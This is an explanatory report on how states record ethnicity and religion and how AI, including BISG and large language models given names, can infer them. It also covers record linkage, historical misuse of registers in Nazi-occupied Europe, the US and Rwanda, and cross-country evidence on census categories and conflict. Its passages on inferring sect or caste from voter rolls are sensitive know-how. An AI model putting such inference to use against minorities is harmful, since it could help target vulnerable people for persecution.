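# Government AI That Classifies People by Ethnicity or Religion, and the Risk of Entrenchment

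## How states record ethnicity and religion, and what inference by AI adds

Many governments record their residents' ethnicity or religion. Of 138 national census questionnaires from 1995 to 2004, 87 had a question on ethnicity, race, tribe or national origin. Some states also keep the answer in a permanent file on each resident, and some print it on an identity card. A government can ask the same question to fight discrimination or to exclude people. AI models can now also predict a person's ethnicity or religion from a name, a face, a voice or a record of behaviour, and can do so without the person's knowledge.

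### Censuses, registers and identity cards

A census is a periodic count of everyone in a country. The United Nations' *Principles and Recommendations for Population and Housing Censuses* (2025), which serve as the international standard, recommend one at least every ten years. Enumerators record each person separately, often by name, but the statistical office publishes totals for districts and small groups and keeps individual answers confidential. A police officer should therefore be unable to look somebody up in a census, but only the law and the statistical office's own discipline prevent this.

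A population register is a continuously updated government file of named residents that officials routinely use to look people up. The United Nations Statistics Division's *Population registers* gives administration as a register's primary function and includes taxation, voting, military service and "police and court reference" among the uses. The basic entries include date of birth, sex, citizenship and marital status. Even if the register omits ethnicity, officials can look it up by linking the register to another agency's file that records it.

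When an identity card shows the holder's ethnicity or religion, anyone entitled to inspect the card, such as a soldier at a checkpoint or a school clerk, can read it without access to a database. *Discriminatory State Practices Involving National Identity Documents with Impacts on Religious Freedom* (Taylorian, 2025) lists Afghanistan, Brunei, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Malaysia and Pakistan among the countries that make people declare a religion to obtain a card. Iraqi cards issued after 2016 no longer show religion, but applicants still have to state one, and a chip in the card stores it. Taylorian recommends making the entry voluntary rather than removing it, because people who have left the religion of their birth may need a document to prove they have left.

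States can combine these forms of record. Norway assembled its 2001 census from about 30 registers, according to the encyclopedia entry *Population Registers*. A personal identification number makes it easy to link each resident's entries across registers. Once residents have such numbers, the content of any single register matters less.

### Whose answer it is

A declared category is the ethnicity or religion a person states for themselves. The instructions for Russia's 2002 census, reproduced in IPUMS International's *Questionnaire Text*, required enumerators to record the "nationality" (in Russian usage, the ethnic group) that the respondent gave, without prompting. If the respondent refused to answer, enumerators had to enter "none". The United Nations also recommends letting people name several ethnicities or decline to answer, since ethnicity is partly subjective and its categories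 should have "movable boundaries".

An ascribed category is one that an official assigns, whatever the person says. Iraq's identity card application system records Bahá'ís as "Islam", although they belong to a separate religion founded in nineteenth-century Persia. Taylorian explains that courts therefore handle their marriages, custody disputes and inheritances as if they were Muslims.

An inferred category is a model's prediction from other data about the person. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) gave large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) the names of 3,500 Lebanese voters and had them pick one of seven religious sects for each. Lebanon's voter roll already records sect, so Dasanaike could check the guesses.

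Official records, such as China's identity card, often mix categories people choose with categories assigned to them. The Research Directorate of Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board, citing the identity card law, lists "nationality", meaning ethnic group, among the items on the card, along with name, sex and date of birth. "Recorded category" is the safest term for such an entry, because the card does not show whether it was chosen or assigned. Under rules in force since 2016, a child can take only the father's or mother's group, from the state's list, and has few chances to change it later. Parents from different groups choose which of the two the child takes. The demographic analysis *族际通婚家庭子女的民族成份选择及其对民族人口变动的影响* (*Ethnic Identity of Children from Interethnic Marriage Families*) found that where one parent was Han (China's majority) and the other was not, 79% of children took the minority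 category.

### The five steps of a system that sorts people

The operators of such a system choose the categories, obtain labelled examples, predict a category for each person, link the prediction to a named record, and act on it. At every step, errors can occur, and an official or engineer may have to make choices that the data do not settle.

**Choosing the categories.** Before Myanmar's 2014 census, the government drew up a list of 135 ethnic categories. A few days before enumeration began, it refused to count anyone who declared themselves Rohingya, a Muslim minority, according to a paper in the 2019 World Statistics Congress volume *Invited Paper Session (IPS)*. An accuracy test would not detect this kind of fault, because a model that sorted everyone perfectly into the 135 groups would still label no one Rohingya. Many systems also give each person only the most probable label, so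 someone of mixed descent gets a label they might never have used for themselves.

**Obtaining labelled examples.** A labelled example is a record that someone has already assigned to a category, correctly or not. Labels for faces are usually someone else's judgement. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) describes annotators ascribing a race to each photograph, whereas in other fields people might supply their own. Official labels can also follow odd rules. From 1989, US birth statistics gave a newborn the mother's race. If she reported several, the newborn was recorded as Hawaiian if that was one of them, and otherwise as the first race listed on the form, according to the Alaska Department of Health's *Determination of Child's Race*. A model trained on labels like these reproduces the annotators' judgements or the agency's rule.

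Large language models can do without this step. Dasanaike's follow-up paper, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), attributes this to their training text, in which names already appear beside ethnic and religious identifiers. But an operator without labels cannot measure the models' errors. For Uganda and Nepal, Dasanaike could only compare predicted totals with census totals, which can match even when many individuals are misclassified.

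**Predicting.** Prediction works through proxies. A proxy is a data item that is not ethnicity or religion but predicts it, such as a surname, a dialect or an address. The standard US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses surname and place of residence. It takes the share of each race among people with a given surname and multiplies it by the share of that race's members who live in the person's district:

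P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to one. The formula assumes that surname and place of residence are unrelated among people of the same race. Inference from bodily or behavioural measurements, such as face or voice, is usually called biometric categorisation, which assigns people to groups without necessarily identifying them.

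Recall is the share of a group's members that a classifier finds. Precision is the share of the people it assigns to the group who belong to it. *ℓBISG* (2026) points out that a simple list of typical names omits the names of many members, which lowers recall, and may include names that outsiders share, which lowers precision.

Precision also depends on the base rate, the group's share of the population being classified. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 90% of a group's members and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. In a city of 100,000 where half the people belong to the group, it flags 45,000 members and 2,500 others, so its precision is about 95%. If the group makes up only 2% of the city, the same classifier flags 1,800 members and 4,900 others, and its precision drops to about 27%. (In general, with recall *r*, false-flag rate *f* and base rate *b*, precision is *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1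 − *b*)).) Researchers often balance their test samples. The Lebanese test, for example, had 500 voters from each sect, regardless of the sect's size. Balancing is a sensible way to compare groups, but precision in a balanced sample does not carry over to a whole country.

The operator's main choice at this step is the threshold of evidence for flagging someone. A lower threshold finds more members of the group but usually flags more outsiders too.

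**Linking records.** Where every resident has an identification number, attaching a prediction to a person's file is easy. Otherwise, software has to decide whether two records refer to the same person. Older methods compare spelling, so they can rate different names as close matches and miss nicknames: on one common measure, "Robert" and "Roberta" score 0.97 out of 1, while "Robert" and "Bob" score 0.50. Dasanaike's follow-up paper introduces EnsembleLink, a program that uses pre-trained language models and can also match records across different scripts and abbreviations. It links 1,000 records to a file of one million in about ten minutes on one graphics processor. Someone still has to decide how certain a match must be. If the threshold is low, the software can attach a correct prediction about one person to another person's file.

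**Acting.** In Myanmar, an identity card shows the holder's ethnicity and home area. People usually need the card for public schools, medical services and bank accounts. *For Myanmar's ethnic groups, ID cards can help*, from the broadcaster Radio Free Asia, describes how those details could link a holder to the groups fighting the military, which took power in 2021. Function creep, the use of data or a system for a purpose other than the one that justified it, can cause this sort of harm even when the recorded ethnicity is correct. When a model has inferred the category, an official acting on it may see only the label and not how uncertain the inference was.

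### What inference changes

A state that infers people's ethnicity or religion from their names does not need to ask them. The option to refuse to answer, which the Russian instructions allowed for and the United Nations recommends, does not protect someone whose name is already on file. A ban on asking is not a technical barrier to inference either. Dasanaike presents the method as a way around missing data in countries such as France, which prohibits the collection of racial and ethnic data, and Turkey, which avoids collecting it because it is politically sensitive.

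The operator can also choose the category after collecting the data. With a language model, the categories are a few words in the written instruction, so the operator can switch from castes to sects by changing those words. In this way, a voter roll that officials compiled to run an election can become a file on ethnic groups. Dasanaike tried this on samples from full national rolls in Uganda, Nepal and four other countries. Most of the rolls came from public election websites or online archives.

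AI inference makes deleting a category a weaker protection. If a government removes ethnicity from its register but keeps names and addresses, a later government can infer much of the deleted information, though how much depends on the names. The best model in the Lebanese test found 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 12% of Roman Catholics, so deletion would still protect some groups fairly well and others hardly at all.

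A clerk could always guess a religion from a surname, and BISG predates today's language models. Language models make such inference possible with less work and on a wider scale. A single doctoral candidate ran these tests across several countries and scripts. The tests are good evidence that this is feasible, but they are not evidence that any government is doing it.

### Entrenched categories and entrenched regimes

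Category entrenchment means that an official category becomes fixed in law, administration and people's own identities. Regime lock-in means that a government becomes so hard to remove that its rule could last indefinitely. The two are easy to confuse because both involve permanence.

Syria shows that the entrenchment of a category is distinct from the entrenchment of a government. According to Taylorian, Jewish Syrians are the only religious community in the country whose passports and identity cards list their religion, and the practice is a remnant of the Asad government, which fell in December 2024. In Jordan, wrong religious entries persist for some third-generation Bahá'ís, but these have no obvious bearing on how long the monarchy will last. A government could also hold on to power through informers and patronage while redrawing its ethnic categories every ten years.

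So a finding that official categories became real identities does not show that classification keeps rulers in office. That would require evidence about the rulers, for instance that governments able to sort people by group survive longer than they otherwise would because they spot opponents sooner or set groups against each other.

### The kinds of evidence

Historical cases, such as the use of wartime population registers in persecution, can show what officials did with a list once they had it. They are poor evidence of how often officials misuse such lists, because historians have less reason to write about registers that did no harm. Cross-country studies are better for finding general patterns in how categories affect groups, but governments create categories in response to existing divisions, which makes cause hard to separate from effect.

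Accuracy experiments measure how well a system predicts ethnicity or religion under known conditions. The test sample is rarely the population that a state would classify, and an experiment cannot show what a state intends. Leaked and public documents from police forces and their suppliers can show intent, although a specification does not prove that the system worked or that anyone used it. Case reports of function creep can establish that data moved from one use to another, but only in the cases that somebody exposed.

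Legal analysis can establish what a rule forbids or permits, but not whether anyone obeys it. EU law, for example, gives its strictest protection to special category data, which include racial or ethnic origin and religious belief. Its AI Act permits the systems it defines as high-risk if their provider and user meet set duties. Theory and statistics on how governments survive bear most directly on lock-in, but the statistics describe past regimes, most of which had much weaker tools. The institutional record shows which safeguards have held so far, though a safeguard has not been tested much if no government has seriously tried to break it.

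## Historical cases: registers and identity cards in persecution

Officials in Nazi Germany, the occupied Netherlands, the wartime United States and Rwanda all used records of ethnicity or religion against the people listed in them. Some used the records to find people's addresses, others to check strangers' identities or to learn how many members of a group lived in an area. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) lists ten cases in which officials misused population data in connection with major human rights abuses, or tried to build systems that made such misuse likely. It counts six of the ten as part of the Holocaust.

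### Germany: from declared religion to ancestry

Germany held a census in June 1933, less than five months after Hitler became chancellor. Earlier governments had planned it for 1930 but postponed it to save money. Like previous German censuses, it included a question on religion, and about half a million people declared themselves Jewish. The answers were of limited use to a government that defined Jews by descent, because a baptised Protestant with four Jewish grandparents was counted as a Protestant.

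The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 classified people as Jews mainly by the number of their Jewish grandparents. In the census of May 1939, every household had to fill in an extra card stating whether each member's grandparents were Jewish "by race", and return it in a sealed envelope. Residents had previously declared their own category, but now they reported facts about their grandparents and the state classified them under the law.

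A decree of July 1938 gave Jews until the end of the year to apply for identity cards marked with a large J. From January 1939, Jews whose first names the interior ministry did not consider recognisably Jewish also had to add "Israel" or "Sara". A policeman or clerk could tell from the card how the state classified its holder, without access to census files.

Historians disagree about how far the Gestapo used the 1939 census cards to organise deportations. Its local offices had already compiled their own card files, largely from membership lists that they forced Jewish communities to hand over. So the argument that the regime needed a census to find German Jews is fairly weak.

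There is better evidence that statisticians were willing to help. Responsible Data's *Dangerous Data* quotes one of them, Friedrich Zahn, calling Hitler's government "statistics-friendly". Richard Korherr, a well-regarded demographic statistician, became SS leader Heinrich Himmler's statistical specialist. Seltzer and Anderson attribute Korherr's conduct, and that of most of the other twentieth-century officials they studied, more to opportunism and professional zeal than to ideology.

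### The Netherlands: a register built before the invasion

In 1938 H. W. Methorst, head of the Dutch Central Bureau of Statistics, reported rapid progress on a population register that would follow each resident "from cradle to grave". He expected it to simplify municipal administration and help social research. Germany invaded in May 1940, and by early 1941 J. L. Lentz, Methorst's successor at the registration office, had adapted the system to create special registers of Jews and Gypsies.

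In January 1941 Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who governed the Netherlands for Hitler, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register before 24 February. As far as historians know, hardly anyone refused. Of the 160,820 people who registered, the Germans treated 140,001 as Jews, generally because they had at least three Jewish grandparents (Croes 2006, *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*).

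Municipal clerks copied the details from each form onto the person's card in the population register, then sent the form to a central inspectorate in The Hague. There, staff and 25 typists from the Jewish Council, a body through which the Germans passed on their orders, made two copies of a separate card index of Jews. One copy went to the German office that selected people for Westerbork, a transit camp from which trains began leaving for the death camps in July 1942. Because the index took months to complete, the German Security Police also ordered municipalities, province by province, to send lists of their Jewish residents.

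About 107,000 Jews were deported from the Netherlands, and about 5,200 of them survived, according to Consider the Source New York's *Netherlands During Holocaust*. Including those who hid, fled or obtained exemptions, 27% of the Jews in the country survived the occupation. In Belgium, 60% of about 66,000 Jews survived, and in France, 75% of about 320,000 did.

On 27 March 1943 members of the Dutch resistance, some in police uniforms, overpowered the guards at the Amsterdam population registry and set off explosives inside. They destroyed only a minority of the cards, and the Germans later executed twelve people for the attack. The attack probably did little to help the city's Jews, since deportations had been under way for eight months and copies of the card index existed elsewhere. It may have done more to help other people living under false names, because the police could no longer check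 some forged identity cards against the originals.

#### How much the register explains

Seltzer and Anderson argue that the register played an important role in the high Dutch death rate. Besides comparing the Netherlands with Belgium and France, they write that Jewish refugees from Germany and other countries died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews because the refugees avoided registration. Croes's figures do not support this. Nationally, German Jews were no more likely to survive than Dutch Jews. They did better in Amsterdam, perhaps because some held posts on the Jewish Council there. Jews of other nationalities did survive more often, but the people in Croes's data came from registration lists, so avoiding registration cannot be the reason.

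Croes and a colleague, Peter Tammes, calculated survival rates for 306 municipalities by matching the lists that municipalities had made for the occupiers against a memorial book of the dead. Anyone they could not match counted as a survivor. Spelling mistakes and wrong birth dates therefore pushed the rates up, by about 2.5 percentage points on average. That is small beside the differences between towns:

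| Municipality | Jews on the lists | Survived |
|---|---:|---:|
| Winschoten | 430 | 12.1% |
| Groningen | 2,881 | 23.0% |
| Rotterdam | 8,368 | 23.6% |
| Amsterdam | 77,252 | 25.3% |
| The Hague | 13,829 | 35.4% |
| Utrecht | 1,908 | 45.9% |
| Enschede | 1,264 | 52.1% |
| Tilburg | 326 | 63.9% |

All municipalities registered Jews in the same way, so registration cannot explain why a Jew from Enschede was more than twice as likely to survive as one from Groningen. Croes concludes that registration could at best make persecution easier. In the 47 municipalities with at least 100 Jews, survival was lower where more of the local police were pro-German. It was higher where there were more Catholics, and where more Jews had converted to Christianity, since converts could put other Jews in touch with Christians who might hide them. Whether the mayor was pro-German made no significant difference.

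Croes thinks the hunt for Jews in hiding, which was fierce in some parts of the country, best explains the low Dutch survival rate. In Amsterdam, a group of 54 Dutch Nazis caught about 8,370 Jews for bounties, though not all of them had been in hiding. In the southern province of Limburg, hunters caught about 10% of the Jews in hiding, roughly a third of the Amsterdam rate, according to JTA's *In eye of Nazi storm, Dutch Jews found unlikely refuge* (2014). JTA also reports that 2,200 Jews survived in Limburg. That is more than the 1,441 on the lists Croes used for the province, so many must have come from elsewhere to hide.

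The register could still have lowered survival in every Dutch town, even though it cannot explain differences between towns because it was the same in all of them. On Croes's own figures, the hunt for Jews in hiding accounts for little of the gap in survival between the Netherlands and Belgium. The police and bounty hunters caught at least 12,000 of roughly 28,000 Jews in hiding in the Netherlands, compared with at most 8,240 of about 30,000 in Belgium. At the Belgian rate of capture, about 4,300 more people would have survived in the Netherlands, which is 3 percentage points of a 33-point gap. Croes thinks the true number of arrests may have been several thousand higher, but even then the hunt would account for less than 10 points. Much more of the gap comes from the share of Jews who hid, which was about a fifth in the Netherlands and nearly half in Belgium.

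A good register might help explain that difference. Dutch identity cards were hard to forge, which made life underground more dangerous. From September 1942, about half of the Amsterdam Jews whom the Germans ordered to report for transport did not turn up. The police then needed addresses because they had to look for them at home.

But a comparison of three countries cannot separate the effect of the register from the other differences between them. Nazi civilians with close ties to the SS ran the Netherlands, while the German military administered Belgium and occupied France. The Vichy government in France resisted the persecution of native-born Jews but cooperated in the persecution of immigrant Jews. The Netherlands had few forests to hide in and no border with a friendly country. Survival also varied within Belgium, from 35% in Antwerp to 65% in Liège.

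### France: the dispute over René Carmille

René Carmille, an army official, headed the French statistical service during the occupation. In 1941 the service ran a census of working-age people in the unoccupied zone that asked whether they were Jewish. Some favourable accounts describe Carmille as a saboteur who stalled the work and kept the answers to that question off the punched cards that the service's machines read. He belonged to the resistance. The Germans arrested him in 1944, and he died in the Dachau concentration camp in 1945.

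Seltzer and Anderson judge Carmille much more harshly. They group him with Gunnar Jahn, the head of Norway's statistical office, as an official who took advantage of the political climate under occupation to propose major new data collections, and so exposed vulnerable people to further risk.

Carmille's death does not settle the matter, since an official can propose a register in 1941 and obstruct it later. Delay is also ambiguous, because an overstretched office produces late results. An instruction to leave the column unpunched, or testimony from machine operators who received one, would be much stronger evidence. The French survival rate is not evidence of sabotage either, because the Paris police had a separate file of Jews from a registration that the Germans ordered in 1940, and they used it for the mass arrests of July 1942. France still had a much higher survival rate than the Netherlands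 despite this file, which is another reason not to attribute national death rates to records alone.

### The United States: small-area tables, then names

The 1940 US census recorded race, and Japanese was one of the categories. *Statistics on Japanese Population and Evacuation*, a wartime summary, reports that 126,947 people of Japanese ancestry lived in the United States, 112,555 of them in California, Washington and Oregon. A 1929 law allowed only sworn Census Bureau employees to see individual returns and prohibited any use of the information that would harm the people it described.

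Anderson and Seltzer's *Discussion* (*Journal of Official Statistics*, 2006) traces the efforts to remove the confidentiality of census returns, which began two years before the attack on Pearl Harbor. In late 1939 the Justice Department and military intelligence agencies proposed opening individual returns to investigators. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover attributed the proposal to the Census Bureau's repeated refusals to supply information, including in a case that involved a Japanese American. The Census Bureau's director, William Austin, opposed the change, and its backers dropped it in early 1940.

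Austin had to retire in early 1941. His successor, J. C. Capt, began working to loosen the law within days of taking over. A bill passed the Senate that year but stalled in the House. A few days after Pearl Harbor, Capt proposed an executive order to get around the ban, which also failed. He then arranged for an amendment to the Second War Powers Act, which became law in late March 1942. Anderson and Seltzer explain in a separate paper on statistical confidentiality that section 1402 of the Act let the Secretary of Commerce hand over individual census records.

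The bureau began helping the army before the Act passed. Two days after Pearl Harbor, it released the first of a series of special tables on people of Japanese ancestry. In January 1942 it supplied counts for census tracts, which are small divisions of a city or county. From late February it lent the army a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick. It also supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block.

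Seltzer and Anderson call such tables mesodata, meaning totals for areas small enough that officials can use them to conduct operations on the ground. They distinguish mesodata from macrodata, which are totals for large areas, and microdata, which are records of individuals. Confidentiality law usually protects only microdata. Kenneth Prewitt, who directed the bureau from 1998 to 2001, says in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible* that the tables identified no individual but showed the army which blocks to go to.

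About 112,000 people left the exclusion area, 107,000 of them under orders, and most of those ordered out went to camps. The tables must have helped the army plan, but it may not have needed them to find people. It posted its exclusion orders in public, and most families reported as instructed. In the foreword to the Western Defense Command's *Final Report on the Evacuation of Japanese from Certain Military Areas* (1943), the Secretary of War praised the Japanese population for complying. Names would have been most useful for tracing the few who did not comply. In February 1942, *The New York Times* reported that officials wanted census data for "mopping up" people who had eluded the evacuation.

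The U.S. Census Bureau denied for decades that it had ever given out names. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reports that in 2007 Anderson and Seltzer found memos proving it had. On 4 August 1943, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau, whose department included the Secret Service, asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area. The bureau complied within seven days. The list had 79 people on it, according to HeraldNet.

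Seltzer takes the speed of the reply as a sign that the bureau had handled such requests before. The suspicion is reasonable, but the memos do not show that the bureau released Japanese Americans' names anywhere else. A year before Seltzer's claim, the bureau official Hermann Habermann had written in *Rejoinder* that a search of army and other records had found no evidence of unlawful disclosure in 1942. The 1943 list, which was legal to disclose at the time, does not contradict that narrower claim, but it does refute the old denial.

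The Census Bureau's help does not explain why the removal happened. John DeWitt, the general in charge on the West Coast, argued that ethnicity determined loyalty, according to the National Park Service's *Loyalty*. Hoover, whose agency had wanted the individual census returns, thought nobody had made the security case for mass removal. The same census recorded the race of more than 14,000 people of Japanese ancestry who lived outside the three coastal states, but the army did not order a mass removal of those living inland. In Hawaii, where people of Japanese ancestry made up over a third of the population, the authorities interned only a small fraction of them.

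### Rwanda: from colonial booklets to the roadblocks

Belgium governed Rwanda from the First World War until 1962, ruling through a mostly Tutsi elite and treating the Tutsi minority as racially superior to the Hutu majority. The political scientist Timothy Longman, quoted in Ideas for Peace's *Intolerably Inferior Identity*, describes this as "indirect rule based on the principles of racial hierarchy". Identity booklets were introduced with a census in 1930, according to *The Social Life of IDs in Contemporary Africa*, and from the early 1930s they classified each holder as Hutu, Tutsi or Twa. Seltzer and Anderson write that registration helped to fix categories that had been fairly loose.

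The Belgians switched their support to the Hutu in 1959, but the identity cards stayed in use after that change and after independence. Piton (2021), in *Papers to Ward Off the Threat*, argues that the new republic kept the categories because they let it control the place of Tutsi in society and politics. So by 1994 the system had served policies first in favour of the Tutsi and then against them.

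Besides the identity cards, each commune (a local government district) kept a register classified by ethnicity. Every month it sent the prefecture and the capital, Kigali, population statistics and lists of individual births, deaths, marriages and moves. Once a year it also sent a list of the whole population. The central government therefore had both local statistics and individual records on where Tutsi lived. Seltzer and Anderson write that the organisers of the 1994 genocide used information from the register to plan and assist the killing, but they add that nobody had yet worked out the register's role in detail.

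The use of the cards at roadblocks is much better documented. Soldiers and militiamen stopped people, demanded their papers and killed many of those whose cards identified them as Tutsi. In *Death and Identity in Rwanda*, the journalist Richard Dowden describes two cards he still has, which were found at a roadblock in 1994. One belonged to a 20-year-old Hutu and the other to a 39-year-old Tutsi, whose photograph has a bloodstain across it. The killers murdered more than half a million people, most of them Tutsi, in about a hundred days.

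Many of the killers in Rwanda did not need identity cards to identify Tutsi, because Hutu and Tutsi had lived side by side for generations and people in the countryside usually knew their neighbours' categories. *Papers to Ward Off the Threat* describes the government's long-standing fear that Tutsi were obtaining false Hutu papers. In 1994, people checking identities also used other means of verification, and a Hutu card might not save someone whom the men at a roadblock suspected of being Tutsi. The cards probably made the most difference on main roads and in towns, where killers and victims were strangers. The post-genocide government removed ethnicity from the cards.

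### What a record adds

About one in 64 residents of the Netherlands counted as Jewish under the German rules of 1941. Police checking people at random would have had to check 64, on average, to find one, but with a list they could go straight to an address.

The cases are good evidence that records make it easier for persecutors to find people. How much easier depends on what the persecutors already know. A list adds little in a village where everyone knows which families are Tutsi, but a great deal in a city like Amsterdam. It also becomes less useful once people leave their registered addresses, and the police then depend more on informers and identity card checks. This may be why Croes found such large differences between towns with identical registers, since police zeal and local help probably mattered most after people had gone into hiding.

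A benign purpose at the time of collection was poor protection against later misuse. In three of the four main cases, officials had created the data before the persecution and for another stated purpose. The Dutch register was for administration and research, although the occupiers added a registration designed for persecution. The American census was for statistics. The Rwandan cards were a tool of discrimination from the start, but the colonial policy behind them favoured the group whose members later became the victims. Germany is the exception, because although its 1933 census was routine, the 1939 ancestry cards and the marked identity cards followed from racial policy.

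Classifying people by name does not require their cooperation, but it would have been a poor substitute for the forms that 160,820 people completed in 1941. A surname usually comes from only one of four grandparents, so a model given only names would misclassify many people under a rule based on ancestry.

These cases do not show that records cause persecution. Seltzer and Anderson chose them because abuses had occurred, and they warn that the cases may not be representative. A fair test would compare similar places under the same persecutor, some with a register and some without, and none of these cases comes close. Mass killing has also happened without lists of this kind. In Kyiv in September 1941, the Germans put up notices ordering the city's Jews to assemble, then shot more than 33,000 of them in two days at the Babyn Yar ravine. Seltzer and Anderson accept that an abuse may go ahead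 even if officials refuse to supply data, but they expect it to be less efficient, so that some people survive who would otherwise have died.

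## Comparative studies: how official categories change groups, and what counting is good for

The historical cases cannot show how dangerous official categories are in general. Estimating that requires comparing countries that classify people with countries that do not. Most of these comparisons use censuses, because old census forms are fairly easy to find and code.

### Counting and conflict across countries

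Lieberman and Singh (2017), in *Census Enumeration and Group Conflict*, gathered 1,333 census questionnaires from 156 countries, covering 1800 to 2005. Three quarters asked about race, language, religion, caste, indigeneity, tribe or ethnicity. Such questions became less common between the 1930s and the 1990s, then more common again in the 2000s. Balaton-Chrimes and Cooley (2022), in *To count or not to count?*, suggest that they may have returned because more governments wanted figures on inequality.

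Lieberman and Singh tested whether countries that asked any of these questions had more ethnic conflict after 1945. Their models control for income, population, type of government, colonial history and other factors. The odds ratios below compare countries that counted with countries that did not, so a value of 2 means the odds of conflict were twice as high in countries that counted. The ranges come from versions of each model with different control variables.

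| Outcome | Period | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---:|
| A new ethnic war begins in a given year | 1946–2005 | 2.1–2.9 |
| Ethnic violence in a given decade | 1950–2000 | 3.0–4.3 |
| Violent ethnic conflict | 1990–1996 | 6.8–9.1 |
| Any politically relevant ethnic group exists | 1946–2005 | 2.8–3.6 |

The figures for war are the easiest to interpret. New ethnic wars began in only 1.6% of country-years. Given that average, an odds ratio of 2.8 would correspond to a yearly risk of roughly 0.7% in countries that did not count and 1.9% in countries that did. The odds ratios for violent conflict in the 1990s are larger but very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to about 40, because they rest on about 140 countries with one observation each.

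#### Which came first

States with bitter ethnic divisions may be more likely to count their ethnic groups, so the census could be a result of those divisions rather than a cause. To address this "chicken-and-egg" problem, Lieberman and Singh measure counting before the conflict, control for ethnic, linguistic and religious diversity, and rerun the models leaving out one country or one world region at a time. The association between counting and conflict holds in all of these tests. They also point out that anthropologists identified over 1,000 ethnic groups in nineteenth-century Africa and that nearly every modern African state contains several of them, yet ethnicity plays no part in politics in some of these states.

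These checks account for diversity better than for hostility. Two countries can have the same mix of groups but very different histories of grievance, and a one-year lag does little to account for a conflict that began fifty years earlier. The war model controls for earlier ethnic wars, but groups can be hostile for a long time before they fight.

A better test compares each country with itself before and after it starts counting, which removes the effect of any permanent difference between countries. Lieberman and Singh report such a test for the number of politically relevant groups. With Russia, the Soviet Union and China included, the estimated effect is practically zero (−0.04, with a standard error of 0.10). They attribute this to the extreme number of groups in those countries and prefer the estimate without them. Excluding them is statistically defensible, but it leaves out the Soviet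 Union, perhaps the best-known case of a state building up official nationalities.

Lieberman and Singh take their explanation for the association from their earlier article, *The Institutional Origins of Ethnic Violence* (2012). They argue that a category becomes powerful once a state uses it consistently in at least two institutions, such as the census and identity documents. People then have to keep choosing from the state's list and start to see others in those categories. A quarrel between two neighbours can become a quarrel between their groups, and leaders can recruit fighters more easily. They compare eleven countries of southern Africa, four of which had ethnic civil wars after 1945. They treat each state's choice of categories as a historical accident, and much of their causal argument depends on that assumption.

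#### Counting, or what governments do with the count

Governments that count groups often distribute power among them too. *The colonial origins of ethnic warfare* (Lange, Jeong and Amasyali, 2021) tried to separate these practices in 50 former British and French colonies that became independent after 1945. It scored each colony by how many kinds of category its censuses had used, from none to five, and recorded whether some communities had reserved seats or separate electorates in the legislature.

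The census score had no clear relationship with later ethnic civil war. Its odds ratios ranged from 0.65 to 0.88, and none differed significantly from 1. The odds of a new war were 2.8 to 4.6 times higher where some communities had special representation. They were about 17 times higher at independence, and the difference shrank over several decades. Jeong likewise found limited or mixed effects of census categories in the British Empire and Myanmar.

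Lange and colleagues had data on only 63 outbreaks of war, and their confidence intervals do not rule out a moderate harmful effect of counting. Colonies that counted more kinds of group also tended to teach in several local languages, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two policies. Still, this study is probably the better evidence about cause, because it includes policies that accompanied the census. It suggests that counting is most dangerous when seats or other shares of power depend on the result.

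Other studies fit that reading. Strand and Urdal (2014), in *Hear nothing, see nothing, say nothing*, found that publishing census data on group identity was associated with a lower risk of armed conflict in countries with stable institutions and a higher risk in countries with unstable ones. They had reasoned that in an electoral system with weak institutions, news that one group is growing faster than another indicates who will win elections. *Consociationalism and the politics of the census* compares Bosnia and Northern Ireland, which both share power between groups. It finds that disputes over the census are more likely under "corporate" designs, which guarantee positions to named groups, than under "liberal" ones, which share power among whichever parties win votes.

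A census can also set off violence directly. In 2014, a boycott of the census in Myanmar's Rakhine State turned into attacks on international aid agencies, according to the International Crisis Group's *Counting the Cost*. Officials had already cancelled a pilot there because they feared violence.

### Labels on identity cards

Evidence on identity cards is much thinner. The usual reference is Jim Fussell's *Group Classification on National ID Cards as a Factor in Genocide and Ethnic Cleansing*, a paper presented at Yale University in November 2001. It draws mainly on Nazi Germany and Rwanda and argues against putting group labels on national cards. Ideas for Peace quotes Fussell's description of the Rwandan cards as a "facilitating factor in the commission of genocide".

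This argument rests on cases and gives no effect size. Estimating one would require comparing the rate of mass violence in countries with such labels and in similar countries without them. Reverse causation is obvious in the German case, since the government marked Jews' cards because it already meant to persecute them. Reverse causation is less of a problem for Rwanda, where the labels were about sixty years old by 1994. But Belgian rule produced both the labels and much of the hostility, so the order of events does not prove that the cards increased the killing.

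The Rwandan roadblocks are good evidence for Fussell's more modest claim, that a label helps killers who have already decided to kill. Fortify Rights' *New report links Myanmar genocide with Holocaust, Rwanda* adds that militias there also killed people who had no documents. Throwing away an identity card was therefore no protection. Fortify Rights sees a similar danger in the National Verification Cards that Myanmar has pressured the Rohingya to accept.

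### How a category hardens

Cross-country statistics reveal little about how an entry on a form comes to matter to the people it describes. The process is easier to follow within single countries.

#### Caste in the Indian census

Caste existed long before British rule, but its names and rankings differed from place to place. From the 1870s, census officials tried to fit local castes into tables for whole provinces. In 1901 the census commissioner, Herbert Risley, asked for castes to be listed in order of their social standing in local opinion.

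People noticed that the government was ranking them, and caste associations petitioned for new names and higher ranks. After the 1911 census, the official who had run it in Bengal reported that the petitions he had received weighed one and a half maunds, or about 56 kilograms. To argue for a higher rank, a caste needed an agreed name, a history and somebody to speak for it, so petitioning helped loosely connected local groups to organise.

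The anthropologist Bernard Cohn, whose study Lange and colleagues cite, found that the census made caste much more salient and contributed to competition and conflict. Historians disagree about how much of modern caste the British created. The petitions are better evidence that the census changed how people acted on caste than that it invented the divisions.

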